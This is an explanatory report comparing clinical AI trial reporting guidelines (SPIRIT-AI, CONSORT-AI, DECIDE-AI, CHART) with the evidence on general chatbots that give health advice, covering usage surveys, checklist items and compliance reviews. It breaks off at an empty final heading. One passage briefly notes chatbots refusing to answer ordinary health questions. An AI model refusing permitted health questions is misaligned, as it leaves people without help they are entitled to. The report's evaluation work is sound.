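# Clinical AI trial standards and general chatbots that give health advice

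## What are clinical AI reporting guidelines, and why compare chatbots with them?

Clinical AI reporting guidelines are checklists of what researchers should include when they write up a study of an artificial intelligence (AI) system in health care. International expert groups have published several since 2020. SPIRIT-AI covers the plan of a clinical trial, CONSORT-AI covers its results, and DECIDE-AI covers the small early studies in which people first use a system in real care. These studies typically test a tool with a defined medical job, such as finding disease in a scan.

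A general assistant is a chatbot offered for almost any task, not for one medical purpose. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text of its own. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. People ask them about rashes, lab results and chest pain, and most of the evidence on the quality of their answers comes from test questions and written cases. Whether that evidence would satisfy the standards of clinical AI trials depends on what kind of standards they are, and in one respect they are weaker than the word "standards" suggests.

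### Why medicine has reporting guidelines

A doctor reading a trial report knows only what the investigators chose to include. In a randomised controlled trial, investigators assign people by chance to either a treatment or a comparator, which is whatever the other group uses instead. If the report leaves out how they assigned people, or how many dropped out, nobody else can judge how far to trust the result, though regulators and health officials may still act on it.

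The first CONSORT statement (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a guideline for reporting randomised trials, appeared in 1996, according to Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*. The 2010 edition, which CONSORT-AI extends, lists 25 items that every report of a randomised trial should contain. Medical journals around the world endorse CONSORT, and Liu and colleagues credit it with substantially improving trial reports.

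Many other kinds of study have reporting guidelines like CONSORT. The EQUATOR Network (Enhancing the Quality and Transparency of Health Research) promotes them and maintains online resources for the people who write and use them. The network's *What is a reporting guideline?* defines one as a "checklist, flow diagram, or structured text" that guides authors in reporting one type of research and was developed using an explicit method. A guideline lists the minimum information needed for a reader to understand the study, for another researcher to repeat it, and for a doctor to use it in a decision. Guidelines are also meant to reduce waste, since a study that nobody can interpret wastes money and effort. The network's mission statement, in *what we do and how we are organised*, includes cutting avoidable waste of both.

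AI research had problems with trial reporting by 2019. In May of that year, Liu and colleagues searched ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry, and found 316 registered trials of AI interventions. Sixty-two were complete, and seven had published results. Only two of the studies referred to CONSORT, the general checklist for reporting trials, in their reports. CONSORT also lacked items specific to AI, such as which version of an algorithm the investigators had used.

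### How experts agree on a checklist

The EQUATOR Network's *How to develop a reporting guideline* describes a process that starts with establishing a need, continues with literature reviews and registration, and ends with publication and later updates. A vote was the central step in developing the AI guidelines.

For CONSORT-AI, the organisers drew up 29 candidate items from published work and expert advice. In September 2019 they invited 169 people, including clinicians, statisticians, computer scientists, journal editors, regulators, companies and patients, to an online Delphi survey, in which experts give their opinions in successive rounds. Respondents scored each item from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant "important and critical". The first round drew 103 responses and the second 91. In January 2020, 31 of the participants met for two days in Birmingham, England, to discuss 41 items, made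 up of the original 29 and 12 that respondents had proposed. They voted anonymously, and an item needed 80% support to be included. The final list adds 14 items to CONSORT.

DECIDE-AI was developed in much the same way. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, started with 54 items and put them to 123 experts in the first round and 138 in the second. After the first round, the organisers dropped only two items outright, both on health economics, which many respondents regarded as a separate kind of evaluation. A group of 16 then met online in June 2021 and applied the same 80% threshold, so an item needed 13 votes if everyone voted. They settled on 17 items specific to AI and 10 that would suit almost any study.

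A vote like this yields informed opinion about what readers need to know, but does not measure which omissions do the most damage. A different group might also have chosen different items. The main protection against that is the breadth of the panels. DECIDE-AI, for example, involved 151 experts from 18 countries.

### The stages of evaluation

The DECIDE-AI paper, by Vasey and colleagues, includes a figure that compares the path of a medical AI system from development to general use with the path of a new drug. This figure may be the most useful part of the paper for judging chatbots.

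A program that warns hospital staff when a patient is about to deteriorate can be evaluated in several stages. In an in silico evaluation, its developers run it on the stored records of past patients and count how often it is right, which doesn't affect anyone's care. In a silent or shadow evaluation, the program runs on the hospital's current patients but staff do not act on the output, so investigators can check its performance on current data without exposing anyone to its mistakes. In an early live evaluation, nurses and doctors act on the warnings on a small scale while investigators watch for harm and for how staff use the program. A comparative prospective evaluation is a larger study, planned in advance, that follows patients whose staff have the program and patients whose staff do not, to find out who fares better. Surveillance continues after release because rare failures may appear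 only once many people use a system.

| Stage for medical AI | What happens | Nearest drug stage | Reporting guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| In silico | Developers test on stored data | Preclinical studies | TRIPOD-AI, STARD-AI |
| Silent or shadow | The system runs in a real setting, without affecting care | None | STARD-AI |
| Early live | A few users act on the output | Phases 1 and 2 | DECIDE-AI |
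| Comparative prospective | Investigators compare outcomes with and without the system | Phase 3 | SPIRIT-AI (plan), CONSORT-AI (results) |
| Surveillance | Monitoring continues after release | Phase 4 | None in the 2022 overview |

TRIPOD-AI is for models that predict a diagnosis or a future outcome, and STARD-AI is for studies of diagnostic accuracy. The boundaries are not strict, and Vasey and colleagues note that more than one study design can suit a given stage.

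Drug developers look for safety problems in small groups in phases 1 and 2 before they test effectiveness at scale in phase 3, and Vasey and colleagues want AI tested in the same cautious order. But developers may update AI software halfway through a trial, whereas a drug's chemistry stays fixed, and the software's effect also depends heavily on the person using it. The DECIDE-AI group therefore also borrowed from surgery, where the operator's skill matters and the technique keeps changing.

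Good results in computer tests don't guarantee good results with patients. One reason is dataset shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the patients it is used on. Even a small shift can substantially change performance and expose patients to harm. In 2022, Vasey and colleagues reported that some algorithms had matched human experts on stored data, but that there was little high-quality evidence that such systems improved clinicians' performance or patients' outcomes. Researchers call this gap the "AI chasm".

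### Guidelines, methods and law

People often use the word "standard" for reporting guidelines, instructions on how to run a study, and legal requirements, although these have different purposes.

A reporting guideline concerns how a study is written up. Logullo, MacCarthy and colleagues (2020), of the UK EQUATOR Centre, make this point in the title of their paper, *Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms*. An investigator who tests a system on 20 patients with no comparison group can complete the checklist honestly. Doing so doesn't correct the study's weaknesses, but it lets readers see them.

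DECIDE-AI does not prescribe a fixed study design. Instructions on running a study come from other sources, such as the UK Medical Research Council's guidance on evaluating complex interventions and the IDEAL framework for evaluating new surgical techniques.

Reporting checklists "are not binding on anyone", according to KTDRR's *Reporting of Research*, a guide from a US centre that helps researchers put findings into practice. It describes the groups behind them as often self-appointed. A journal can refuse a paper that ignores CONSORT, but no guideline obliges a company to run a trial, so a developer that has never run one has not broken any of them. Medical device regulators do have legal power to demand evidence before a product goes on sale, though whether their rules cover general assistants is a separate question.

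"Meeting the standard" can mean reporting a study completely or having evidence from a late enough stage, and a study can do one without the other. A team that tests a chatbot on a thousand written cases might document the exact model version, the scoring and every failure. That would be a well-reported in silico study, but it would not show whether any patient did better. Another team might randomise thousands of patients but fail to name the model, so its evidence would come from a late stage but its report would fall short of CONSORT-AI. Praise or criticism of the evidence on chatbots is hard to interpret unless it is clear which meaning is intended.

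### How many people ask chatbots about health

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health-related questions. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) had put the figure at more than 230 million in June. In January, OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) had put it at one in four of more than 800 million regular users, or about 200 million, with more than 40 million asking on any given day. That would be growth of half in six months, though some of it may come from a broader definition, because the January figure was for "healthcare" and the June figure was for "health and wellness questions", which included insurance and healthier habits.

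Surveys provide a check on usage that doesn't rely on a company's own count. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026, in which 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. The share was 44% among adults under 30 and 17% among those 65 and over. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), from the health policy organisation KFF, reports 32% for the past year. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports 25%, based on a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults from late 2025. The three surveys asked different questions, so the differences between their results are a poor guide to how fast use is growing.

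How people act on the answers matters more here than how many people ask. In the Pew survey, 25% of all adults had used a chatbot to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. In the Gallup survey, 14% of people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days had skipped a visit to a health professional because of the answers they got. King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) reported that 15% of 2,093 UK adults surveyed had used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a family doctor or another National Health Service provider. Of those who had used a chatbot for health advice, 21% had at some point decided against seeking professional help because of an answer it gave.

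These are people's own accounts. The King's College London researchers concede that some of the complaints will have been too minor to need a doctor, and say there is no way to know which without clinical oversight. A survey can count the visits people skipped, but researchers would have to follow the patients to find out whether skipping them did any harm.

The person typing is not always the patient. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 US users sent more than 40 million messages a week about health care for someone else, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities*.

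### The case for the comparison, and the case against

The argument for holding general assistants to clinical standards starts from these numbers. At 300 million people a week, a harmful error that reached only one user in 10,000 would reach 30,000 people every week. Vasey and colleagues call an evaluation live when the decisions a system supports affect patients' care. By that definition, much ordinary chatbot use is already live, even if no one is studying it. The public got the product before the early live and comparative studies that would usually come first. Although DECIDE-AI covers systems that support human decisions rather than replace them, the guidelines don't confine AI to the clinic, and Liu and colleagues list patients and the public among the possible intended users of an AI intervention.

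But a chatbot may be closer to a search engine than to a medical device. People have looked up their symptoms online for decades, and nobody required search companies to run randomised trials first. YouGov found that 24% of Americans still turn first to a search engine for health information, compared with 8% who turn first to an AI tool. Many people also use chatbots alongside a doctor. In the Gallup survey, 59% of recent users had done their own research with AI before a visit, and 56% had done so after one. In the King's College London survey, 76% of those who had used a chatbot for health advice said it had at some point encouraged them to seek professional help. An older and much smaller survey, by Yun and Bickmore (2025), suggests some wariness. Of 63 people who had used chatbots for health information, 48% followed the advice, a lower rate than for search engines or health websites.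 But only 19% cross-checked it, which was also a lower rate.

OpenAI describes its product in similar terms, as "supporting, not replacing" medical care. However, the comparison with a search engine is becoming weaker as both products change. Search engines now write answers themselves, and 55% of the recent users in the Gallup survey had got health information from AI inside a web search. Since July 2026, OpenAI has been rolling out a ChatGPT feature that lets US users connect their medical records and ask how a new lab result compares with their earlier ones, which a page of links cannot tell them.

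## What do SPIRIT-AI, CONSORT-AI and DECIDE-AI require?

CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the general checklist for randomised trials. Most of them concern the AI system, because the general checklist already covers how investigators recruit patients, assign them to groups and analyse the results. SPIRIT-AI has 15 items for trial plans, nearly all of which match an item in CONSORT-AI. DECIDE-AI gives much more space to the people who use the system.

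Most medical AI in 2020 detected or diagnosed disease or sorted patients by urgency, and Liu and colleagues concede that this probably shaped the CONSORT-AI list. Their examples therefore need some adapting for a chatbot. Suppose investigators recruit adults who have a new symptom. Half use a general assistant to decide what to do about it, and the other half do whatever they would normally do.

### The system and its job

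Item 2a requires investigators to explain the system's intended use, including its purpose, its users and its place in the patient's care. Liu and colleagues point out that the same system could replace part of a clinician's decision, add to it or adjudicate it. A trial of a system as a second opinion does not test it as a replacement. For the imagined chatbot trial, "answering health questions" would be too vague, but a trial could test "helping adults with a new symptom choose between self-care, a doctor's appointment and emergency care." The title or abstract must also state the intended use and that the intervention involves AI.

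Under item 5(i), the report should state which version of the algorithm the trial used, whether earlier studies used the same version, and whether it changed during the trial and, if so, what changed and why. Liu and colleagues give the unique device identifier as an example of a good label, because a manufacturer has to replace this code when it updates a medical device. A chatbot's product name is a poor substitute. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, note that "GPT-4" has covered at least four models that perform differently. They recommend that investigators give the exact version, the date of use and the means of access. The means of access matters because a chatbot's website may add hidden instructions or tools such as web search, whereas a direct software connection to the model gives investigators more control.

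Item 4b concerns the setting. Liu and colleagues give examples such as whether a site needed a particular vendor's equipment, special computing hardware or a cloud connection, and whether anyone adjusted the algorithm using local data. For a chatbot, the equivalents include whether participants used a phone or a computer, had a free or a paid account, and had the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations switched on. Any of these could change the answers they got.

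Item 25 requires investigators to state whether and how other people can get the system or its code, and what restrictions apply. The paper gives no worked example. Anyone can use a chatbot such as ChatGPT, but the company controls the model and may withdraw the tested version before the trial's results are published.

### From the patient's information to a decision

CONSORT-AI item 4a(ii) requires a trial report to give entry criteria for data as well as for people. In Liu and colleagues' example, a patient qualifies for the trial because they can lie flat for a CT scan, but the scan is too poor for the system to use. The investigators have to report that as an exclusion of data. If they exclude the scan after randomisation, the patient leaves the analysis but still counts as enrolled. Without this item, a team could discard the hard cases without readers knowing. A chatbot trial might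 accept only messages in English, or only those that give the user's age and how long the symptom has lasted. If participants can type anything, Ko and colleagues want the report to say so and acknowledge the consequences.

Item 5(ii) covers how investigators acquired, selected and prepared the data. Liu and colleagues give no example for this item either. For a chatbot, the trial report would state whether participants described the symptom in their own words, copied a script or had a nurse type for them, and whether any software altered the message before it reached the model.

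Item 5(iii) covers poor-quality or missing data, such as a heart tracing spoiled by the patient's movement. Investigators should report how much of the data was affected, how they identified the problems and what they did about them, including any effect on the patient's care. They should report the same for the comparison group, since a bad scan hampers a radiologist too. The item first got 77% of the vote, just under the 80% threshold, and passed with 97% after the panel reworded it.

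The missing data in a chatbot conversation are whatever the user did not think to mention. Someone with chest pain may leave out that it spreads to the arm. The chatbot might ask about this, and a report could give the share of conversations in which it did. But the investigators would not know what was missing unless they also questioned or examined the participant.

Human–AI interaction means how people give a system information, read its output and act on it. Item 5(iv) covers how people give the system information and the expertise they need to do so. In Liu and colleagues' examples, a clinician marks the areas of a tissue slide for the system to analyse, and an endoscopist picks the video clips it will check for polyps. If the trial report leaves this out, readers can't tell whether an error occurred because the person departed from the instructions or because the system failed. A chatbot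 user writes the whole input, so the report would need to describe any instructions participants received and how much they already knew about health.

Item 5(v) covers the system's output, which may be a diagnosis, a probability, a recommended action, an alarm or an automatic change to a drug infusion. A chatbot's reply can contain several of these. For example, it might list five possible causes, advise a visit to the doctor and add that the problem is probably minor. Investigators would have to specify which part they are measuring. An obvious choice is the recommended course of action (the disposition), which can range from self-care to calling an ambulance.

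Item 5(vi) requires the report to explain how the output contributed to decisions. Liu and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer system that produces a percentage likelihood. The report should state the rule for acting on that number, such as removing the lesion if the diagnosis is positive and the probability is above 80%. It should also describe how the comparison group reached decisions, and any difference between what the protocol intended and what people did.

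An 80% threshold lets a reader see how the number led to the operation. Chatbot users are given no such rule. Someone told to see a doctor "soon" may go that afternoon, wait two weeks or ask the chatbot again in the hope of a better answer. A trial report could still give the share of participants who followed the advice and describe what the others did.

### Errors

Item 19 requires investigators to report the results of any analysis of performance errors and how they identified the errors, or to explain why they did no such analysis. A performance error is any failure of the system to perform as expected, from a small loss of accuracy to a wrong prediction or no output at all. The panel worried that AI can make mistakes that are hard to foresee and that could be catastrophic if repeated across a very large number of patients.

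The investigators have a lot of freedom to decide what counts as an error, though they should preferably base the decision on earlier evidence. For a chatbot, the clearest example is under-triage, which means advising less urgent care than the case requires. But a team that counted only under-triage would record no error when the chatbot sent a healthy person to an emergency department, or when it recommended the right level of care but a dangerous dose of a painkiller.

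Errors are hard to define for some uses of AI. Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, reviewed 65 trials, including several of mental health chatbots. They struggled to decide what would count as an error in AI-delivered counselling or therapy, where errors may be difficult to verify unless the output is obvious nonsense. They suggest that reporting harmful effects might suit such systems better, though those can also be hard to detect.

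Because AI systems can be systematically biased, Liu and colleagues also encourage investigators to compare error rates between groups of patients, though no CONSORT-AI item requires this.

### What SPIRIT-AI adds before a trial starts

SPIRIT-AI applies much the same list to the protocol, which sets out the investigators' plans in advance. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020) includes one item with no counterpart in CONSORT-AI, item 6a(ii), which is a description of the existing evidence for the system, published or not, or of the lack of it. Investigators should consider whether that evidence comes from a similar use, setting and population. A chatbot's score on a medical licensing exam would be weak support for a trial with worried members of the public, and a protocol that followed SPIRIT-AI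 would have to show this mismatch.

SPIRIT-AI item 22 requires a trial protocol to describe any plans to identify and analyse performance errors, or to justify having none. Investigators have wide freedom to decide what counts as an error. If they publish their definition in the protocol before the first participant enrols, they can't narrow it after seeing the results without readers being able to tell.

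### The people who use the system

DECIDE-AI's 17 AI-specific items have 28 parts, many of which concern people. After a long debate, the group decided that users should count as study participants. According to Vasey and colleagues, users' characteristics, such as experience, can affect how well a system works. Under DECIDE-AI, investigators therefore describe how they recruited users, whom they excluded, and users' characteristics and training. CONSORT-AI covers users' expertise and training but has no item on recruiting them.

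DECIDE-AI defines a user as a person who interacts with the system to inform their own decision-making, and states that the user may be a patient. In a hospital, a nurse who reads a warning from an AI system is the user, and the person being treated is the patient. Someone who asks a chatbot about their own rash is both, so a study would have to report their age, medical condition and experience with chatbots. If a parent asks about a child's fever, the parent is the user and the child is the patient.

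Several other items go further than CONSORT-AI:

- **Use in practice (item 10).** Investigators report how much exposure users had to the system, how many times they used it and whether they kept to the intended use. In a chatbot study, some participants might never open it, and others might use it mainly to ask about a different illness.
- **Modifications (item 11).** The report gives the timing of each change to the system, the reason for it and any difference in outcomes afterwards.
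- **Agreement (item 12).** Investigators report how often users agreed with the system, why they departed from its recommendations and whether it changed their minds. To detect a change of mind, they would need to ask chatbot users what they planned to do before the conversation started.
- **Errors and harm (item 13).** Errors include those of the software, the hardware and the users. For each significant error, the report gives the rate, the apparent cause, whether anyone could correct it and any effect on care. Harm includes indirect harm, which for a chatbot might mean a delayed visit to a doctor.
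- **Usability and learning curves (item 14).** Usability is how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily people can use the system for their purpose. A learning curve plots their performance against their experience. A person's tenth conversation with a chatbot may go better than their first, or worse if they have stopped checking the answers.

The experts had mixed opinions about changing the system during a study. Changing it halfway through a large comparative trial can make the results impossible to interpret, and some researchers consider this impermissible unless the protocol allows for it. An early study has more modest aims, so under DECIDE-AI its investigators could, for example, rewrite a chatbot's instructions in the third week because it had missed an emergency, as long as they did so safely and reported the change.

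DECIDE-AI also makes a comparison group optional, because early studies are usually too small to show whether a system is effective. Investigators don't have to perform every analysis on the list. For example, a team that did not study learning curves can satisfy that part of item 14 by saying so and giving a reason.

### What the groups left out

The CONSORT-AI panel decided to exclude "continuously evolving" systems, which keep training on new data while in use. Its members knew of no tangible examples in health care in 2020. They still considered it vital that developers document every software change by version number and plan for surveillance after release.

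A commercial chatbot can cause the same difficulty even if it does not learn from each conversation. Ko and colleagues report that companies update many models frequently without publicly documenting the changes. Item 5(i) covers version changes during a trial, but outside investigators cannot report a change that the company never announced.

DECIDE-AI has no item on trust because there was no accepted way to measure it. Vasey and colleagues accept that trust affects how much a system influences decisions, and that it changes as users gain experience. The group left out interpretability, or how well people can understand the reasons for an output, on similar grounds. Some of the experts also doubted that an output has to be interpretable to be clinically useful. Vasey and colleagues admit that a consensus process tends to be conservative, since only widely accepted ideas get enough votes.

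Leaving out trust matters more for chatbots than for hospital software, because a doctor can check a recommendation against their training, while many members of the public have little basis for judging an answer beyond how much they trust it. The item on agreement partly makes up for the omission, since it covers whether people followed the advice and why.

DECIDE-AI's scope has a similar problem. It covers only systems that support human decisions, which includes a chatbot whose user reads an answer and then decides whether to go to hospital. But the human in a clinical study is usually a professional who might catch a mistake. A member of the public also counts as a user but may not be able to catch one.

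### The 2025 revisions

The general checklists changed in April 2025. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* adds seven items, revises three, deletes one and introduces a section on open science. The list now has 30 items instead of 25, according to *CONSORT 2025 statement*, a summary by the European clinical research network ECRIN. The new items in the *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* include how investigators assessed harms, handled missing data and involved patients and the public, and how the intervention and comparator were actually delivered.

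A chatbot trial that follows the 2025 CONSORT list would have to report what participants did with the chatbot as well as what the investigators offered them. This requirement brings CONSORT closer to DECIDE-AI.

The *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) revised the protocol checklist in parallel. The revised checklist has 34 items, two of them new, and puts more emphasis on harms and on describing the intervention and comparator.

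Neither SPIRIT-AI nor CONSORT-AI appears to have been updated to match the newer SPIRIT and CONSORT checklists. In October 2026, Ko and colleagues still treated the 2020 version of CONSORT-AI as current and called for an extension for generative AI, which produces new text or images. The existing AI items still apply, but their numbers no longer match the main checklists. CONSORT-AI covers access to the AI system under item 25, which was the funding item in the 2010 CONSORT checklist. Funding is now item 5. In 2010, item 5 was the description of the intervention, and CONSORT-AI put the AI system's version number there.

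### How well published trials comply

Several reviews have scored AI trials against CONSORT-AI, and two of them can be used to compare conventional AI with generative AI. Martindale and colleagues covered 65 trials published between September 2020 and September 2022, mostly of conventional systems such as software that spots polyps during a colonoscopy. Ko and colleagues covered 74 reports of generative AI trials published up to April 2026, with a total of 24,150 participants. The intervention was a language model in all but one.

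| CONSORT-AI item | Martindale and colleagues: AI trials | Ko and colleagues: generative AI trials |
|---|---|---|
| 2a(i) Intended use and users | 98% | 80% |
| 4a(ii) Entry criteria for data | 74% | 4% |
| 4b Setting and technical requirements | 98% | 28% |
| 5(i) Version | 20% | 23% |
| 5(ii) How data were acquired and selected | 97% | 12% |
| 5(iii) Poor or missing data | 63% | 0% |
| 5(iv) Human role in the input | 97% | 34% |
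| 5(v) Output | 100% | 95% |
| 5(vi) Contribution to decisions | 100% | 51% |
| 19 Performance errors | 77% | 36% |
| 25 Access | 42% | 42% |

The scores in the second column are much lower, partly because the scoring was stricter. Martindale and colleagues counted an item as met if it did not apply to a trial, whereas Ko and colleagues left such cases out. Ko and colleagues also split most items into several questions and gave credit only if a report answered them all. When they allowed partial credit, the score rose from 12% to 46% for acquiring data and from 34% to 69% for the human role in the input. The score for poor or missing data reached only 5%.

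Trials in both reviews reported the version number poorly, so generative AI is not the cause. The version number is also one of the easiest items to report. Martindale and colleagues found a median score of 90% over all 51 items in the full checklist, but a trial can score 90% and still leave readers unable to identify the system that the investigators tested. Zhong, Zhu and Huang (2025) reviewed AI trials in primary care in *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care*. Ko and colleagues found that trials in that field adequately reported 65% of applicable items.

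The most informative result for health chatbots is on item 5(vi), which covers how the AI's output contributed to decisions. All 23 reports of generative AI for clinicians explained this, but only 6 of the 38 reports of systems for patients or the public did. The reports that left out what people did with the answers were therefore all of trials in which no professional was involved between the answer and the decision.

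In Ko and colleagues' review, the nine reports that cited CONSORT-AI covered 64% of the applicable items, compared with 47% for the rest. This may be because careful teams are more likely to cite the checklist. The reports that cited it were no better at giving the version number. Only two of the 52 journals in Martindale and colleagues' review required CONSORT-AI, and one recommended it.

Ko and colleagues argue that better compliance would fix only some of the gaps, because the items on input data assume that the data exist before the trial begins. Investigators can check a scan's resolution in advance, but they can't check messages that chatbot users write during the trial. Ko and colleagues want these items revised for generative AI rather than dropped.

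CONSORT-AI also has no item for the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or for the settings that control how much the model's answers vary. Ko and colleagues cite a simulation in which researchers submitted four emergency cases to GPT-4o 250 times each at five such settings. When the cases included physical examination results, the model's leading diagnosis was right 100% of the time at the lowest setting and 89.4% at a higher one. A trial report could therefore name the exact model version and still omit a setting that can change the diagnosis. TRIPOD-LLM and CHART, newer guidelines for language models and chatbots, address some of these omissions.

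There is less evidence on compliance with DECIDE-AI. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) scored 19 studies of AI for glaucoma. On average, the studies met 85% of the generic items but only 30% of the AI-specific ones. None reported user training, usability, learning curves or how investigators identified errors.

That is a harsh test, because many of the studies came out before DECIDE-AI. The reviewers also used informed consent as a sign that a study was an early clinical evaluation, but investigators may get consent to use a patient's scans in a study where no clinician acts on the output. Such a study would have no users to train.

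### Six requirements

Most items in the three guidelines fall under five headings, and a sixth heading covers the types of study each guideline applies to. The headings are this report's own, and they make it easier to compare a chatbot study with all three guidelines at once.

| Requirement | What investigators report | CONSORT-AI | SPIRIT-AI | DECIDE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The purpose, patients, users and setting | 1a,b(ii), 2a(i) | 1(ii), 6a(i), 6a(ii) | 2, 5a, 15 |
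| Version and access | The exact system, any changes to it and how others can get it | 1a,b(i), 4b, 5(i), 25 | 1(i), 9, 11a(i), 29 | 4a, 11, 17 |
| Inputs | The information the system received, and what was missing or poor | 4a(ii), 5(ii), 5(iii) | 10(ii), 11a(ii), 11a(iii) | 3a, 4b, 9a |
| Human–AI interaction | Who used the system, how, and what they did with the output | 5(iv), 5(v), 5(vi) | 11a(iv), 11a(v), 11a(vi) | 3b, 3c, 4c, 5b, 7, 9b, 10, 12, 14 |
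| Errors and harms | What counted as an error, how often it happened and who came to harm | 19 | 22 | 6, 13, 16 |
| Live prospective comparison | Outcomes for people with and without the system, in real care | None | None | None |

No item on any of the three lists instructs investigators to run a live prospective comparison. DECIDE-AI assumes a live study but does not require a comparator. CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI assume a randomised trial, which is prospective and has a comparator but need not be live. In 17 of the 74 reports that Ko and colleagues reviewed, the investigators used standardised scenarios or vignettes, which are written descriptions of invented or adapted patient cases, instead of real patients' visits.

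## What do the guidelines written for language models and chatbots add?

Most studies of chatbot health advice involve no patients. Researchers type questions into ChatGPT or another assistant and judge the replies. CONSORT-AI and DECIDE-AI fit these studies poorly, but the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART) covers them. *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (the CHART Collaborative, August 2025) sets out CHART's 12 items and 39 subitems.

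### How the group wrote CHART

The work began with a systematic review, *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (2025). Huo, Boyle and colleagues searched three databases in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. They screened 7,752 articles and found 137 that tested a chatbot's health advice, all but two of which tested ChatGPT. Because the search was so early, the findings describe the field's first papers, and later studies may be better.

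The review produced 120 candidate items. The organisers invited 1,043 people to rate them in an online survey, and 531 took part in both rounds. A panel of 48, including four patient partners, then discussed the items in three four-hour online meetings. The panel members discussed disputed items until they agreed, whereas the CONSORT-AI panel settled its list by anonymous vote. Finally, researchers who had published chatbot studies tested the draft on other people's papers.

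The survey was several times larger than the ones behind CONSORT-AI and DECIDE-AI. However, the group did not record each respondent's professional background, as it concedes in a companion paper that explains the checklist, *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (the CHART Collaborative, 2025). Readers therefore can't tell how many of the ratings came from people who run such studies.

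### Which chatbot the researchers tested

Under item 3a, authors should give the name and version of both the chatbot and the model, and the date of release or last update. The companion paper distinguishes the chatbot from the model. ChatGPT is a chatbot and GPT-4o is a model that has run inside it, and the software around a model can affect the answers. A good label is "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", because "GPT-4o" alone covers several updates. Only one of the 137 studies that Huo and colleagues reviewed fully described the version, and just 59 gave even a model number such as 3.5 or 4.

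Companies don't always announce updates, so the date of each query is a useful backup. Item 6b covers the day, month and year, along with the city and country, because available models and local medical advice vary by location. Fifty-four of the 137 studies gave a date and five gave a location. Item 6a covers how the model was accessed, such as through a website or a direct software connection.

CHART is weaker on settings, where it fills only part of the gap left by CONSORT-AI. Item 4c covers a model's parameters, including temperature, which controls how much the answers vary, but it applies only if the researchers built or modified the model. For an off-the-shelf model, item 4b requires only a citation that identifies it. No item mentions the system prompt, and the glossary defines a prompt as what the user enters.

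### Who wrote the questions

Small changes in wording can change a chatbot's reply. Item 5 therefore covers the full text of the prompts, where they came from, who wrote them and how they changed during testing. Item 6c covers whether researchers started a new chat for each question, because earlier messages can influence later replies.

Huo and colleagues found that 37 of the 137 studies did not explain the source of their prompts. The most common source was expert opinion, used in 43 studies. Twelve studies took patients' questions from websites and forums, and eight took them from social media. Ninety-three studies published all their prompts, but only 65 published all the replies.

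Almost none of the 137 studies described testing their prompts beforehand, which the reviewers count as a weakness. For research on public use, not testing prompts could also be a strength. The companion paper describes researchers rewording a question or sending follow-ups when a chatbot refuses to answer or lists several options without choosing one. The results then show what the chatbot can do for someone who knows what a useful answer looks like, whereas a worried parent might stop at the first reply. CHART does not favour either approach, but readers of a complete report can see which one the researchers used.

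Two subitems cover patient and public involvement, one in writing the prompts (5aiii) and one in judging the replies (7bii). They are included because patients and clinicians phrase things differently, so testing a chatbot on doctors' questions may not show much about how it handles patients' questions.

A study can disclose the source of its questions and still use a poor source. *Performance of large language models in reporting oral health concerns*, a study of advice on the side effects of treatment for head and neck cancer, followed CHART. Two examiners asked ChatGPT and Gemini for the ten most frequent questions on the subject, then entered the resulting 40 "patient questions" into eight language models. The report discloses all this, but none of the questions came from patients.

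### How the researchers judged the replies

Item 7a covers the reference standard, meaning the source of the right answers. Huo and colleagues found that investigators in 89 of the 137 studies had relied on their own opinion without reference to any source. Only 21 studies had used clinical practice guidelines, which the CHART group considers the most important option. Under item 7b, authors also explain how they scored ambiguous replies. For example, a chatbot may call cancer screening "reasonable" without recommending it, and two teams could score that reply differently.

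A chatbot can also answer the same question differently on different days, or a minute apart. Only three of the 137 studies repeated queries to check for this. Item 9a covers statistical methods, "including any evaluation of reproducibility", and the word "any" makes that evaluation optional.

Authors should describe how the wrong replies differed from the reference standard (item 10b) and report their assessment of harmful, biased or misleading replies (item 10c). The companion paper suggests methods such as deliberately trying to provoke dangerous answers, or grading the possible harm on a scale from none to death. This goes further than CONSORT-AI's item on performance errors, which investigators can satisfy by justifying the lack of any analysis. But the harm is hypothetical, because somebody reads a reply and imagines what a patient might do with it. The CHART group accepts that such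 judgements are subjective and that randomised trials might be necessary to show that a chatbot is a safe alternative to usual care.

The companion paper also contains an invented study to show authors how to fill in the checklist. In it, ChatGPT advises on 60 cases of appendicitis and gets 58 right. Under item 10b, the fictional authors report that both wrong replies advised against surgery, and that two surgeons thought one of them could have caused considerable harm. Under item 10c, however, they report finding no replies that might harm a patient. The CHART group warns that its examples are not models of good method, but this one shows that authors can answer every item and still contradict themselves.

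### How the guidelines divide the work

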